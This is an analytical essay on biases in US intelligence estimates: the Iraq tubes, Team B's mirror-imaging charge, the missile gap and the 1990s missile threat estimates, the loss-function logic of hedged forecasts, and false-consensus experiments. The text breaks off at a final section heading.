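The commission believes the failure in 1991 strongly influenced later estimates. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees the joint estimates, observed that analysts worried in 2002 that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991." The commission says analysts systematically discounted the rocket explanation to avoid being fooled again. They had equally good reason to worry about biological weapons. Before the Gulf War they had thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of agent, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to 30,165.

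The dates suggest that the shock of 1991 had a limited effect, at least on the nuclear estimates. If it had been enough to produce an overestimate, it should have done so while the memory was fresh. Instead, the agencies reported for almost a decade that they had no firm evidence of a revived nuclear program, and the Carnegie Endowment judges that their picture of the nuclear and missile programs before 2002 was generally accurate. The agencies changed their minds after they learned of the tubes. The earlier miss probably made analysts readier to accept weak evidence, but the wish to avoid repeating it does not by itself explain the swing from underestimate to overestimate.

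Iraq's past deception contributed to the mistake. It had hidden much of its old program until 1995, and analysts had learned to expect lies. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, some analysts called this a cover story and took it as further evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. But Iraqi officials would have said "rockets" whether or not it was true, so the statement should not have counted as evidence for either use. Albright (2003) notes that David Kay, who led the inspection at Fallujah and later the Iraq Survey Group, spoke about the tubes very differently in October 2003 than he had in September 2002. Having seen the calutrons, Kay had more reason than most to suspect another secret enrichment program.

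Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had earlier reviewed the CIA's failure on Iran at the agency's request, argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2011) that analysts reasoned from Saddam's record. Saddam had used poison gas, sought other banned weapons and resisted inspectors, and he seemed to be following a consistent plan. This explanation does not depend on the miss in 1991. It now appears that Saddam realized in the 1990s he could not keep up large programs under sanctions and inspections, but Jervis finds that nobody in the agencies asked whether his approach had changed. Opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world did not propose anything close to the truth either. Saddam's refusal to cooperate made little sense whether he had weapons or not, since it was likely to get him overthrown.

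Jervis therefore thinks that the agencies should have been less certain but would probably have reached the same conclusion. He compares their evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit against Saddam but not to convict him of a crime. He also doubts that the reports on the analysts' methods would have been so damning if the weapons had turned up. The commission accepts that the original suspicion was reasonable, but it says the agencies "should have been less wrong." Jervis is more convincing on whether Iraq had kept old stocks, since the truth was implausible and very few Iraqis knew it. The commission has the stronger argument about the tubes, because the dimensions of Iraq's rockets were in American files before the estimate was written.

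### Political pressure

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the estimates, and every analyst it asked denied changing a judgment because of such pressure. But the commission said it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments," as quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*.

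Jervis began his study believing that pressure was the main cause, but he wrote in a 2010 letter to The New York Review of Books that the evidence had changed his mind. As far as he could tell, every intelligence service had reached similar conclusions, even in countries that opposed the war, and the American agencies most exposed to pressure had been among the dissenters. The State Department's intelligence bureau, for example, rejected the claim that Iraq had rebuilt its nuclear program.

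Fulton Armstrong, who served on the National Intelligence Council from 2000 to 2004, disagreed, replying that the errors were not so innocent, Commonweal reports. The agencies did resist claims of a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which the administration also wanted. This supports Jervis's view but does not prove that there was no pressure over weapons, because it is easier to give way where the evidence is ambiguous and most colleagues already agree. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, argues that intelligence errors free of administration pressure cannot be blamed for the decision to invade.

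The political scientist Joshua Rovner (2012) blames policy pressure for how the agencies came to treat worst-case scenarios, and argues that relations between intelligence agencies and policymakers collapsed completely. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) distinguishes officials who apply such pressure by bullying analysts from those who signal more subtly which estimates they want. Analysts who told the commission that they had never bent a judgment could easily have remembered being bullied, but they might not have noticed subtler signals.

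According to the commission's report, the Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, on grounds the commission found very thin. The department's analyst denied any political pressure, direct or indirect, but conceded that the department did not want to "come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not rebuilding.

Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, believes that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers realized the war would go ahead whatever they said, and essentially stopped doing serious and unbiased work. This political effect might explain why they did not revise their estimates in the last month before the invasion, when Saddam finally cooperated and inspectors still found no weapons programs. It cannot explain the errors in the October estimate, which the agencies had already written.

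## The 1976 Team B review and the charge of mirror imaging

In 1976, Team B, a panel of outside experts, argued that the intelligence agencies' joint estimates (NIEs) projected American ideas about nuclear war onto Soviet planners. The panel was partly right, but most of its own forecasts overstated the Soviet threat. Similarly, CIA analysts in the later dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes avoided mirror imaging but still reached the wrong answer.

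### How the review worked

The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which thought the NIEs were underestimating Soviet progress in nuclear weapons. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives* (1978), the board proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford in August 1975. William Colby, then director of the CIA, suggested that the board first examine an NIE already in preparation. The board found weaknesses in it and repeated its proposal in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

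Three outside panels took part. Two dealt with missile accuracy and air defenses. The third dealt with Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led it, and its members and advisers included several generals, Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. The "A Team" was the agencies' usual staff, who had already begun work on that year's NIE.

The panels were supposed to work from the same intelligence as the agencies, but the two sides differed in most other ways. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) says that the organizers "deliberately selected" panel members known to take a more somber view of the Soviet threat. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* confirms that this was "by design." The panel had to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the NIEs allowed and, if so, why the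 NIEs had gone wrong. Nobody asked whether Soviet aims might be more modest. The panel first met on 18 August, and its members had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was too little. The A Team was writing a much broader document, and the agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate prominent and articulate opponents.

A fairer test would have needed at least one more outside panel, with members who took a milder view of the Soviet Union and had the same question, files and time. With only one panel, nobody could separate the effect of a fresh look from the effect of choosing people who already disagreed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. The exercise did show that intelligent people could draw very different accounts of Soviet aims from much the same evidence.

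### The charge against the NIEs

Team B began with a real weakness in the evidence. Analysts could use American satellites and listening posts to count Soviet missiles, but could not learn from these sources why Soviet leaders wanted them. Analysts need some idea of what weapons are for to interpret a count of them. The panel argued that if analysts do not state that idea openly, they will unconsciously supply one from their own values.

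Many Americans believed nuclear war would be mutual suicide, so they saw nuclear weapons as useful only for deterrence. Under the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, each side deters the other by remaining able to destroy it even after a surprise attack. The panel thought Soviet leaders rejected this doctrine and wanted forces that could fight and win a nuclear war. In its view, the NIEs kept underestimating the Soviet buildup because analysts missed this difference.

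The panel's best evidence was the record of missile forecasts. In 1964 the estimators wrote that the Soviets did not aim to match the United States and forecast that they would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles in mid-1970. Garthoff confirms the error and gives the actual number as 1,371. Forecasts made over the next few years were also too low. Garthoff blames the errors on an assumption that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with a deterrent no larger than the American one, and perhaps smaller.

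Yet the United States, which also wanted a deterrent, was deploying 1,054 intercontinental missiles. The estimators assumed the Soviets shared the American theory that a few hundred protected missiles were enough, but did not expect them to build far more than that, as the Americans were doing. More thorough mirror imaging would have produced a better forecast, as it would have for the first Soviet atomic bomb. An analyst who expected the Soviets to copy American deployments would have come much closer than 700.

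Team B had a clearer example from 1969, when the estimators moved Soviet bombers and missiles aimed at Europe and Asia into a separate section on "peripheral" forces. They explained that the Defense Department used basically the same method in its own planning. Team B called this "unabashed mirror-imaging," because the Soviets did not organize their forces that way. Garthoff agrees that American estimators failed to see how much Europe and Asia mattered to Soviet planners.

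The panel also observed that the NIEs attributed to Soviet officials the same doubts about civil defense that many Americans had about their own program. This is weaker evidence of mirror imaging, because nuclear weapons have the same physical effects in both countries and Soviet officials could have developed those doubts on their own.

Team B conceded that the NIEs portrayed the Soviet Union as different from the United States in one respect, a deep insecurity rooted in its history. So the estimators had not assumed that the Soviets were just like Americans. Team B disagreed with them about the effect of that history, which it thought had made Soviet leaders expansionist rather than fearful.

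### The panel's own forecasts

Garthoff supplies the later record in this table.

| Team B's judgment in 1976 | Later record |
|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | 235 |
| The Soviets might already have a secret system for finding submarines | No such threat appeared |
| The SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile, would "continue apace" | The Soviets deployed none |
| Civilian needs were unlikely to restrain strategic forces in the foreseeable future | Military spending grew about 2 percent a year from 1976, with weapons purchases almost flat |

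The spending figures contradict the panel's picture of a relentless buildup, though they do not prove that civilian needs caused the slowdown. The CIA similarly overestimated spending growth, putting it at 4 to 5 percent a year until its analysts corrected the figure in 1982.

The CIA thought the Soviets intended the Backfire, a new medium bomber, mainly for targets in Europe and Asia, while the panel thought they might also use it against the United States. The panel forecast 500 Backfires when just over 20 were in service at two bases, and its forecast was more than twice the eventual number. It added that production could go even higher because the aircraft plant was expanding, which is capacity reasoning. It then used this inflated forecast as evidence that the Soviets intended to attack the United States, arguing that so many Backfires, together with a smaller attack aircraft called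 the Fencer, would be more than they needed for nearby targets.

The panel also reasoned from the American FB-111, which had a shorter range than the Backfire. The United States planned to refuel the FB-111 in flight on the way to Soviet targets. The Backfire had refueling equipment too, so the panel concluded that the Soviets could use it the same way. This was a sound argument about what the Backfire could do, but treating it as evidence of Soviet plans was mirror imaging. The panel listed evidence against such plans: the Soviets had few tankers, practiced refueling very little and flew fairly short missions. According to Garthoff, the Soviets eventually trained with the Backfire and deployed it for use against targets in Europe and Asia.

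The panel's reasoning about submarines was worse. American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean, and the 1975 NIE gave the Soviets little chance of doing so within ten years. The panel knew that the Soviets were spending heavily on ways to detect submarines without sound, such as magnetic sensing. Given that effort, it found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might in fact have deployed one.

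Failing to find a system cannot make its existence more likely. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the system exists, and that American intelligence agencies would miss a real one 60 percent of the time but never detect one that doesn't exist. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that the system exists is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.70), or about 20 percent. If the Soviets could hide it perfectly, the chance would stay at 30 percent. The heavy spending was a reason to start with a higher figure, but not to raise it again when nothing turned up. The research might have failed. The panel was more reasonable when it said the chance of Soviet success was not zero and asked for a review by neutral scientists, because the Navy tightly controlled much of the evidence.

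### The case for the panel

Senators Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Malcolm Wallop defended Team B in separate statements printed with the report of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose critics, since the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been so misleading. A similar review in 1962, he wrote, might have needed people who had doubted the missile gap. He proposed judging each side by how well it had "predicted and explained recent events." That test favored Team B in 1978, because the NIEs had underestimated the great Soviet missile buildup, but Team B was failing it by the mid-1980s.

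Wallop objected that the committee had assessed the quality of the two sides' work without asking which was right. He also thought the panel had understood Soviet doctrine. Soviet military writers held that nuclear wars, like other wars, have winners and losers, and that the armed forces' task was to win. The intelligence agencies partly agreed. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (2023), a summary of a joint estimate from January 1977, lists the Soviet refusal to accept mutual assured destruction among the points on which the agencies agreed.

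But Soviet leaders could reject the American doctrine without expecting to win a nuclear war. Garthoff finds no evidence that they ever thought they could gain the superiority needed to survive and win one, though he allows that the question cannot be fully settled. Team B had described the Russian outlook as "confident and aggressive rather than anxious and defensive." Yet in 1981 Soviet intelligence began an alert for a surprise American nuclear attack and kept it up for much of the decade, which looks more like fear than confidence.

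*Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, which Pipes wrote ten years after the review, cites an American official's remark that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail in a war deserved impeachment. Pipes took this as a sign that American thinking had moved away from mutual assured destruction. The remark also shows that a government can prepare to win a nuclear war without wanting to start one. Soviet preparations were therefore weak evidence for the panel's claim that Moscow wanted to dominate the world.

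The National Institute for Public Policy, which reprinted parts of the report in 2025, claims that Team B changed how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. The Senate committee rejected a press claim that the panel had turned the 1976 estimate "around 180 degrees." Garthoff thinks the direct effect was small, although the CIA became more cautious about describing Soviet aims and the armed services' dissents grew stronger.

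### The CIA's later review

In April 1989 the CIA evaluated its record in the paper *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*. According to Garthoff's account of the findings, the NIEs had overestimated every year from 1974 to 1986 how fast the Soviets were modernizing their strategic forces. They had overestimated the initial deployment of 10 of 17 new or modernized weapons and underestimated only one. In 1975, for example, the estimators expected the Soviets to replace 94 percent of their old heavy bombers by 1985. The Soviets replaced about 15 percent.

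The 1974 and 1975 estimates had provoked the critics on the president's board. Those estimates were already too high, at least on the pace of modernization, when Team B complained that the NIEs consistently underestimated the Soviet effort. Team B had found a run of low forecasts from the 1960s, blamed a persistent flaw, and assumed the flaw was still making estimates too low. The 1989 findings concern weapons and cannot settle the argument about Soviet aims, but they bear on it because Team B had offered the scale of the weapons programs as evidence of those aims.

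### What a charge of mirror imaging can prove

Analysts who learn that an estimate rests on mirror imaging have less reason to believe it, but they need facts about the other side to know whether it is too high or too low. American estimators treated Europe and Asia as secondary, and as a result they forecast too many Soviet tankers in the 1950s and too few medium-range missiles around 1960.

Team B offered evidence from Soviet doctrine and history, but it interpreted nearly everything to fit one conclusion. It took Soviet leaders' caution as a sign that they were still weak. It treated their aggressive statements at home as sincere and their more peaceful statements to Westerners as attempts to influence foreign opinion. It even attributed their agreement to limit missile defenses to respect for American technology rather than a loss of interest in building their own. Each interpretation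 was possible, but together they left very little that Soviet leaders could have done to count against the panel's view.

Analysts can use the premise "they are unlike us" to support almost any conclusion. Another analyst might have said that invasions had made the Soviets more fearful than Americans, so they built far more weapons than they needed. That would have explained the buildup of the 1960s just as well. To choose between the two explanations, analysts needed to ask what a fearful government would do that a confident one would not, and then look for it.

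### Competitive analysis as a remedy

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence supported outside reviews but wanted panels with a broader range of views and closer supervision. It also asked estimators to set out the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind competing interpretations. Wallop preferred separate teams, each making the best case it could. Senator Gary Hart thought the existing procedure already allowed dissent, and Air Force intelligence had indeed been making arguments like Team B's in dissents to the NIEs since 1960.

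The committee found the technical panels the most useful, because both sides conceded points and learned from each other. The panels' narrower questions probably helped. Even so, Garthoff reports that Team B overestimated the accuracy of two Soviet missiles, and that the official estimates of 1977 to 1980 contained the same kind of error after Soviet tests went better than expected.

Competing teams are more useful if they have to make dated predictions about the points on which they disagree. The president's board and the director of the CIA had agreed that the panel on objectives would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but the panel spent much of its time criticizing far older estimates. Its forecast for the Backfire bomber was an exception, because it gave a number and a date that analysts could check in 1984.

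## Why estimators lean toward alarm or reassurance

The organizers of Team B chose people who were already pessimistic about Soviet plans, but career analysts often leaned toward the worst case too. Garthoff recounts that they thought this prudent because an overestimate would lead only to "over insurance." A simple calculation shows how far this reasoning should move an estimate, and it can also produce estimates that are too reassuring.

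### The cost of each mistake

Suppose an analyst must report a single number, r, for the size of a rival's missile force, and the true number is X. If X is larger than r, each missile the analyst left out costs c_u. If X is smaller, each missile that does not exist costs c_o. Raising r by one missile saves c_u if the true number is higher than r and wastes c_o if it is not. The analyst should therefore keep raising r as long as

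c_u × P(X > r) is greater than c_o × P(X ≤ r)

and stop when the two sides are equal, which happens when

P(X ≤ r) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1/2, and the best report is the median. If an underestimate is four times as bad as an overestimate, the right-hand side is 4/5, and the best report is the 80th percentile, which has only a one-in-five chance of being too low.

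The less an analyst knows, the further the 80th percentile lies above the median. Suppose the median is 100 missiles and the uncertainty is lognormal, so the true number is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. If the analyst is 80 percent sure that the number is between 41 and 245, a four-to-one hedge raises the reported figure to about 180. If photographs narrow that range to between 88 and 114, the same hedge raises it to only 109. This may help explain why the missile gap grew so large before there were satellite photographs and vanished so soon afterward.

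Cold War estimators probably set c_o, the penalty for overestimating, too low. Garthoff observes that they almost never considered whether Soviet programs might be partly a reaction to American ones. If an inflated estimate led the United States to build more missiles, and the Soviets built more in response, the overestimate would have helped create the threat, which is worse than just buying more missiles than necessary.

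The penalties for error in the formula can also be those the analyst's own office faces, so its estimates can lean high or low without anyone lying. If the office may lose its budget when the threat looks small, or its chief may lose his job after a surprise, its best report is above the median. But if the officials it serves punish a false alarm four times as severely as a miss, its best report is the 20th percentile.

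### Margins on top of margins

Analysts may hedge several times in one estimate, which compounds their caution. To work out how many missiles a country has made, they might multiply the number of production lines, the monthly output of each line and the number of months the lines have been running. If the medians are 2 lines, 5 missiles and 12 months, the answer is 120 missiles. If the three factors are independent and lognormal, each with a 90th percentile 1.9 times its median, a cautious analyst who uses the 90th percentile of each will multiply 3.8 by 9.5 by 22.8 and report about 820. The 90th percentile of the total is only about 365, because the three factors are unlikely to all be that high at once.

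The size of this effect can be calculated with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If the logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of σ, its 90th percentile is 1.28σ above its median, so the three margins add up to 3.84σ. The standard deviation of the total is √3 × σ, or 1.73σ, because independent errors partly cancel. The report's estimate is therefore 3.84/1.73, or 2.22, standard deviations above the median, which is close to the 99th percentile whatever the value of σ. The chance that the estimate is too low is about one in 75, not the one in ten that the analyst believes.

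Stacking does less harm if the factors rise and fall together. A government in a hurry might, for example, open more lines and run them harder. If the factors moved in perfect step, the report's estimate would be at the 90th percentile, as the analyst intended.

### The missile estimates, service by service

During the missile gap, the agencies' forecasts of Soviet missiles roughly matched what each agency stood to gain. Air Force intelligence gave the highest figures, and the intelligence offices of the State Department and the Joint Staff were nearly as high. The CIA's figures were in the upper middle, and the Army's and Navy's were far lower. In December 1960 the Air Force forecast up to 950 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1964 and 1,200 by mid-1965. In June 1961 it still forecast up to 1,150 by mid-1965 and 1,450 by mid-1966. The Soviet force leveled off at 209 launchers from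 1963 to 1965 and did not reach 1,450 until 1971.

The Air Force flew America's strategic bombers and was deploying its intercontinental missiles, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for funding over the Army and Navy, which competed for the same budget. Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, says the Air Force benefited as an institution from inflated estimates, but he finds its motives hard to establish.

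Self-interest does not easily explain the State Department's position, since the department had no missiles to buy. The Air Force's figures are also ambiguous. Parkinson and Potter compared its February 1960 forecasts with those of the joint estimate.

| Soviet missiles on launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Joint estimate | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
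| Later record | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The Air Force agreed with its colleagues about the near future and disagreed only about the period after mid-1961. Self-interest could explain this pattern, because evidence is thinner for later dates and gives a biased forecaster more freedom. A sincere belief that the Soviets wanted overwhelming superiority would also explain it, because a forecast based on that belief would rise further above a more modest one each year.

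A dispute over Soviet manpower is just as hard to interpret. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he had 3,624,000 men under arms, about 700,000 fewer than the American agencies had estimated. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, ordered a review. Each American service re-estimated the size of its Soviet counterpart, and the combined total was higher than before. The CIA then asked the services to justify their claims in detail, and in many cases they could not. By May all of them had accepted that Khrushchev's figure was substantially correct.

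The services may have exaggerated their rivals' strength, but Garthoff also gives a more ordinary explanation, that the Air Force had concentrated on counting aircraft and the Navy on counting ships, and neither had paid much attention to people. In 1952 and 1953 the Soviets had nearly 6 million men, mostly in the army, while American estimates never went above 4.5 million. The U.S. Army would not have made that underestimate if it had always exaggerated its rival's strength to get money.

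Officers could also set their service's position aside. In 1960 two interagency groups examined the Air Force's evidence of Soviet missile sites. The first, led by an Army major and including an Air Force officer, reported in April that the known test range was the only operational site. The second, led by an Air Force major, then checked the suspected sites one by one. In the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, the second group's member from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, recalls that his colleagues put aside "agency parochial positions." His account calls for some caution because he is praising his own group. Both groups also had a narrow question, whether there were missiles at particular places, which probably made agreement easier. A forecast for 1966 left much more room for interests and assumptions.

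### Calm estimates

A calm estimate may come from an institution's wish for reassurance, or the evidence may support it. In April 1950 CIA analysts wrote that even having 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead the Soviet Union to attack. All the military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. According to Garthoff, the CIA gave up the judgment under pressure and joined a revised estimate. The revision was dated 9 June, more than two weeks before the Korean War began, so the war cannot explain the change.

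Officials drafting NSC 68, the main statement of American Cold War policy, took the forecast of 200 Soviet bombs by mid-1954 from the same April estimate and made 1954 the year of greatest danger. They ignored the analysts' judgment about whether the Soviets would use the bombs.

The low missile forecasts of the 1960s seem better explained by a shared assumption that a modest deterrent would satisfy Soviet leaders than by a wish for reassurance, perhaps out of embarrassment over the missile gap. The Air Force had the most to gain from a high number, and in 1964 it thought the joint estimate too low. Yet it still forecast only 600 to 900 intercontinental missiles for mid-1970, when the Soviets actually had 1,371.

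### The missile threat from 1995 to 1999

After the Cold War, critics again accused estimators of being too reassuring. In November 1995 the American intelligence agencies estimated that no country beyond the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile within 15 years that "could threaten the contiguous 48 states and Canada." The analysts also expected flight tests to give at least five years' warning before a missile entered service, according to excerpts reprinted in Lindsay and O'Hanlon's *Defending America*.

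The estimate was politically convenient for the Clinton administration. At a hearing in December 1996, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee said that some officials had used it as a reason to defer a missile defense system. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Rumsfeld Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment* suggests that the administration framed the question to get an answer that minimized the threat.

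Congress ordered an independent review led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director. His panel's report, released in the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), found no evidence of politicization and called the estimate "politically naive." It also weakens the charge that the question was loaded, because the Pentagon's missile defense organization and Space Command had requested the estimate, and they had little reason to want the threat judged small. They had asked for a broader study, but its scope narrowed during drafting.

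The narrower scope still made the result more reassuring. The main judgment left out Alaska and Hawaii, although the analysts believed that a North Korean missile in development might reach parts of both. The panel called this neglect "foolish from every possible perspective." It also found that the analysts had used different standards for different weapons. They dismissed a North Korean intercontinental missile as too difficult to build and therefore gave little thought to motive. They accepted that a country could fire a cruise missile from a ship near the American coast, but saw no good motive for it and dismissed the threat. Either argument might be sound, but analysts who can choose between them can dismiss almost any threat.

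*Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the analysts had worded their main finding with 100 percent certainty, which gaps in the intelligence did not justify. Two years earlier, the agencies had said only that the probability was low. Yet Gates's panel thought the technical case was stronger than the estimate had shown. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its intercontinental missiles, and India more than 15 to develop a satellite launcher.

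In July 1998 a commission under former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld reached a much more alarming conclusion. According to PBS, it found that a country like North Korea could deploy an intercontinental missile within about five years of deciding to develop one, and Rumsfeld cautioned that there might be no strategic warning. *Missile Controversies*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that commission members argued that such countries imported technology and avoided long American-style test programs. They were in effect alleging mirror imaging. The same criticism applied to the panel's historical comparisons, since the countries in them had developed their missiles over many years and many tests.

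On 31 August North Korea tried and failed to launch a satellite. The attempt revealed that the rocket had a third stage, which American analysts had not known about. This made the commission's warning about surprises look much stronger.

The agencies took account of the commission's recommendations in their next estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999). They wrote that by 2015 the United States would most likely face intercontinental missiles from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq. They also described at length what each country "could" do. Some analysts objected, in a sentence that the council printed, that this emphasis on possibilities gave implausible developments too much credence.

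Cirincione (2000) argues in *Assessing the Assessment* that three changes of standard account for almost all the difference between the 1999 missile threat estimate and earlier ones. The agencies gave more weight to what was possible than to what was probable. They counted threats to any of the 50 states instead of 48, which brought the nearest target about 5,000 kilometers closer. They also dated a threat from a missile's first test instead of its deployment, which moved the date about five years earlier. Suppose analysts had believed all along that a country would test a missile able to reach only Alaska in 2008 and deploy it in 2013. That country would pose no threat within the period by the 1995 standard, but would pose one in 2008 by the 1999 standard.

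Some of these changes were reasonable. Including Alaska and Hawaii corrected a mistake that Gates's panel had pointed out. The council defended the use of test dates by arguing that a country might need only one or two missiles to intimidate the United States. Cirincione replies that India had tested its Agni missile in 1994 and a longer-range version in 1999, but had still not put it into production. The emphasis on "could" is harder to defend, because an analyst who wrote that a country could test a missile is not proved wrong if it never does.

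North Korea did not successfully test an intercontinental missile until 2017, and neither Iran nor Iraq had tested one by 2015. The main judgment of 1995 was therefore right, although North Korea's 1998 launch showed that the estimators had been too confident of getting warning.

### Agencies that swing between errors

*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) offers a general explanation for changes like the one between 1995 and 1999. When critics punish an agency for missing a threat, it requires less evidence before sounding an alarm. It then raises more false alarms, critics punish it for those, and it requires more evidence again. In this cycle, which Tetlock and Mellers call accountability ping-pong, the agency changes which mistakes it makes without getting better at telling real threats from harmless ones.

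The original illustration is a forecaster sorting stable governments from unstable ones, but the same trade-off applies to secret weapons programs. Suppose analysts score the evidence on 100 dangerous programs and 100 harmless ones, and the scores form two overlapping bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. If analysts raise an alarm whenever a program scores above the harmless average, they miss 16 dangerous programs and raise 50 false alarms. After complaints about false alarms, they might raise the threshold to the dangerous average. They would then raise only 16 false alarms but miss 50 dangerous programs, for the same total of 66 mistakes. If better methods moved the averages two standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them would give 16 mistakes of each kind, or 32 in all.

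Blame affects numerical estimates in a similar way. An office that expects equal criticism for overestimating and underestimating should report its median estimate. If a scandal means that underestimating would bring nine times as much criticism, the office does best to report its 90th percentile, even though it has learned nothing new about the rival.

Tetlock and Mellers describe their curves as speculative, and the historical evidence for the cycle is mixed. The estimates of 1995 and 1999 fit it fairly well, because Congress attacked the agencies for complacency and they then adopted standards that produced earlier dates for threats. But the North Korean launch also gave them good reason to worry more. The low missile forecasts of the 1960s followed the missile gap, and Garthoff thinks they heightened the alarm of the 1970s, but he does not describe them as a reaction to the gap. On Iraq,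 the agencies did not make the opposite mistake until about a decade after their miss in 1991.

An agency that expects punishment for both errors also has a reason to write forecasts that nobody can score. Tetlock and Mellers note that readers attach very different probabilities to words such as "might" and "likely." "Could" might mean a 20 percent chance or an 80 percent chance, so a forecaster who uses it can claim to have been right whatever happens.

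### Preparing for the worst

Military planners may object that they need worst cases, since a country that prepares only for the median threat will be underprepared half the time. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists a version of this argument, which it calls the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defense, among the usual objections to scoring analysts' accuracy. According to this defense, underestimating an enemy is far more dangerous than overestimating one, so an analyst may reasonably inflate the probability of the greater danger if nothing else will produce the right policy.

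Planners are right to want a safety margin, but analysts can report it separately from the estimate. In the earlier example, the median was 100 missiles and the 80th percentile was 180. An analyst who gives both numbers lets the planner choose. If the analyst reports only 180 and the planner takes it for the median, the planner may apply the same margin again and prepare for about 325, the 95th percentile. That makes sense only for someone who thinks an underestimate is about 20 times as harmful as an overestimate, and the planner thought it was four times as harmful.

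A single built-in margin also cannot fit every decision. In 2002, officers deciding how many protective suits to issue had good reason to assume that Iraq had plenty of chemical weapons. But for a government deciding whether to invade, an overestimate could lead to war.

Tetlock and Mellers propose scoring analysts by a rule that penalizes overprediction and underprediction equally, so that inflating a threat would hurt an analyst's record. Elected officials would then decide how much more they feared one error than the other. Tetlock and Mellers admit that officials may not want this job. Few politicians would accept any chance of missing a radiological attack on an American city, but refusing to risk a miss means accepting any number of false alarms. Some officials may prefer that analysts make that choice for them and hide it in the estimate.

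Hidden margins also lose their value once readers suspect them. If officials learn that analysts usually report 180 missiles when they believe there are 100, the officials may start dividing every figure by 1.8. If an analyst then reports an honest 100, they will conclude that there are only about 55.

Gates's panel proposed another way to keep the two jobs apart. It accepted the agencies' technical case on intercontinental missiles but thought the consequences of being wrong were very serious, so it recommended a standing "Red Team" of inventive technical experts to look for unexpected ways a country might threaten the United States before 2010. The regular analysts could keep reporting what they thought most likely.

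## Experiments and scored forecasts on projection and accountability

The analysts behind the missile gap had little evidence, thought in American terms and worked for agencies that competed for money, so it is hard for historians to tell how much each condition contributed to the error. Psychologists can vary one condition at a time in experiments with volunteers. Researchers have also scored thousands of ordinary forecasts, including the correct ones that histories rarely cover.

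### Expecting others to choose alike

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. The students estimated how many of their peers would choose each option, then said what they would do themselves. In one story, a supermarket asked the reader to sign a release so it could use their filmed praise in a television commercial. Students who would have signed estimated that 75.6 percent of their peers would sign, while those who would have refused estimated 57.3 percent. Averaged over the four stories, students who chose the first option expected 65.7 percent of others to choose it, compared with 48.5 percent among students who chose the second.

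The effect also appeared when the choice was real. An experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and 48 agreed. On average, those who agreed thought 62.2 percent of others would agree, while those who refused thought 33.0 percent would.

60 percent had actually agreed, so projection led one group to a nearly correct estimate and the other far from it. People who project can also underestimate how many others share their preference. In a story about term papers, 80 percent of the students preferred to write alone, but those students guessed that only 67.4 percent would. Projection, like mirror imaging, can therefore produce estimates that are too high or too low.

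Students who refused to wear the board also thought that agreeing revealed more about a person's character than refusing did, while those who agreed saw little difference. Similarly, an analyst whose own government would never build a certain weapon may see a rival's decision to build it as evidence of the rival's character and overlook the circumstances the rival faced.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated two of the stories with far more people. The two groups' estimates were 69.2 and 43.4 percent among the 7,205 people who read the supermarket story, and 72.5 and 48.8 percent among the 7,827 who read one about a traffic ticket. These gaps are 1.18 and 0.95 standard deviations, slightly larger than in 1977. The same project failed to reproduce several other published findings, so its successful replication of this one is useful evidence.

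Most of this research concerns students and the general public. But *False Consensus Effect*, a review by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, cites a 2024 finding by Furnas and LaPira that lobbyists and journalists also projected their own views onto the public. Both jobs involve knowing about public opinion, so professional experience does not seem to remove the tendency.

### When projection is reasonable

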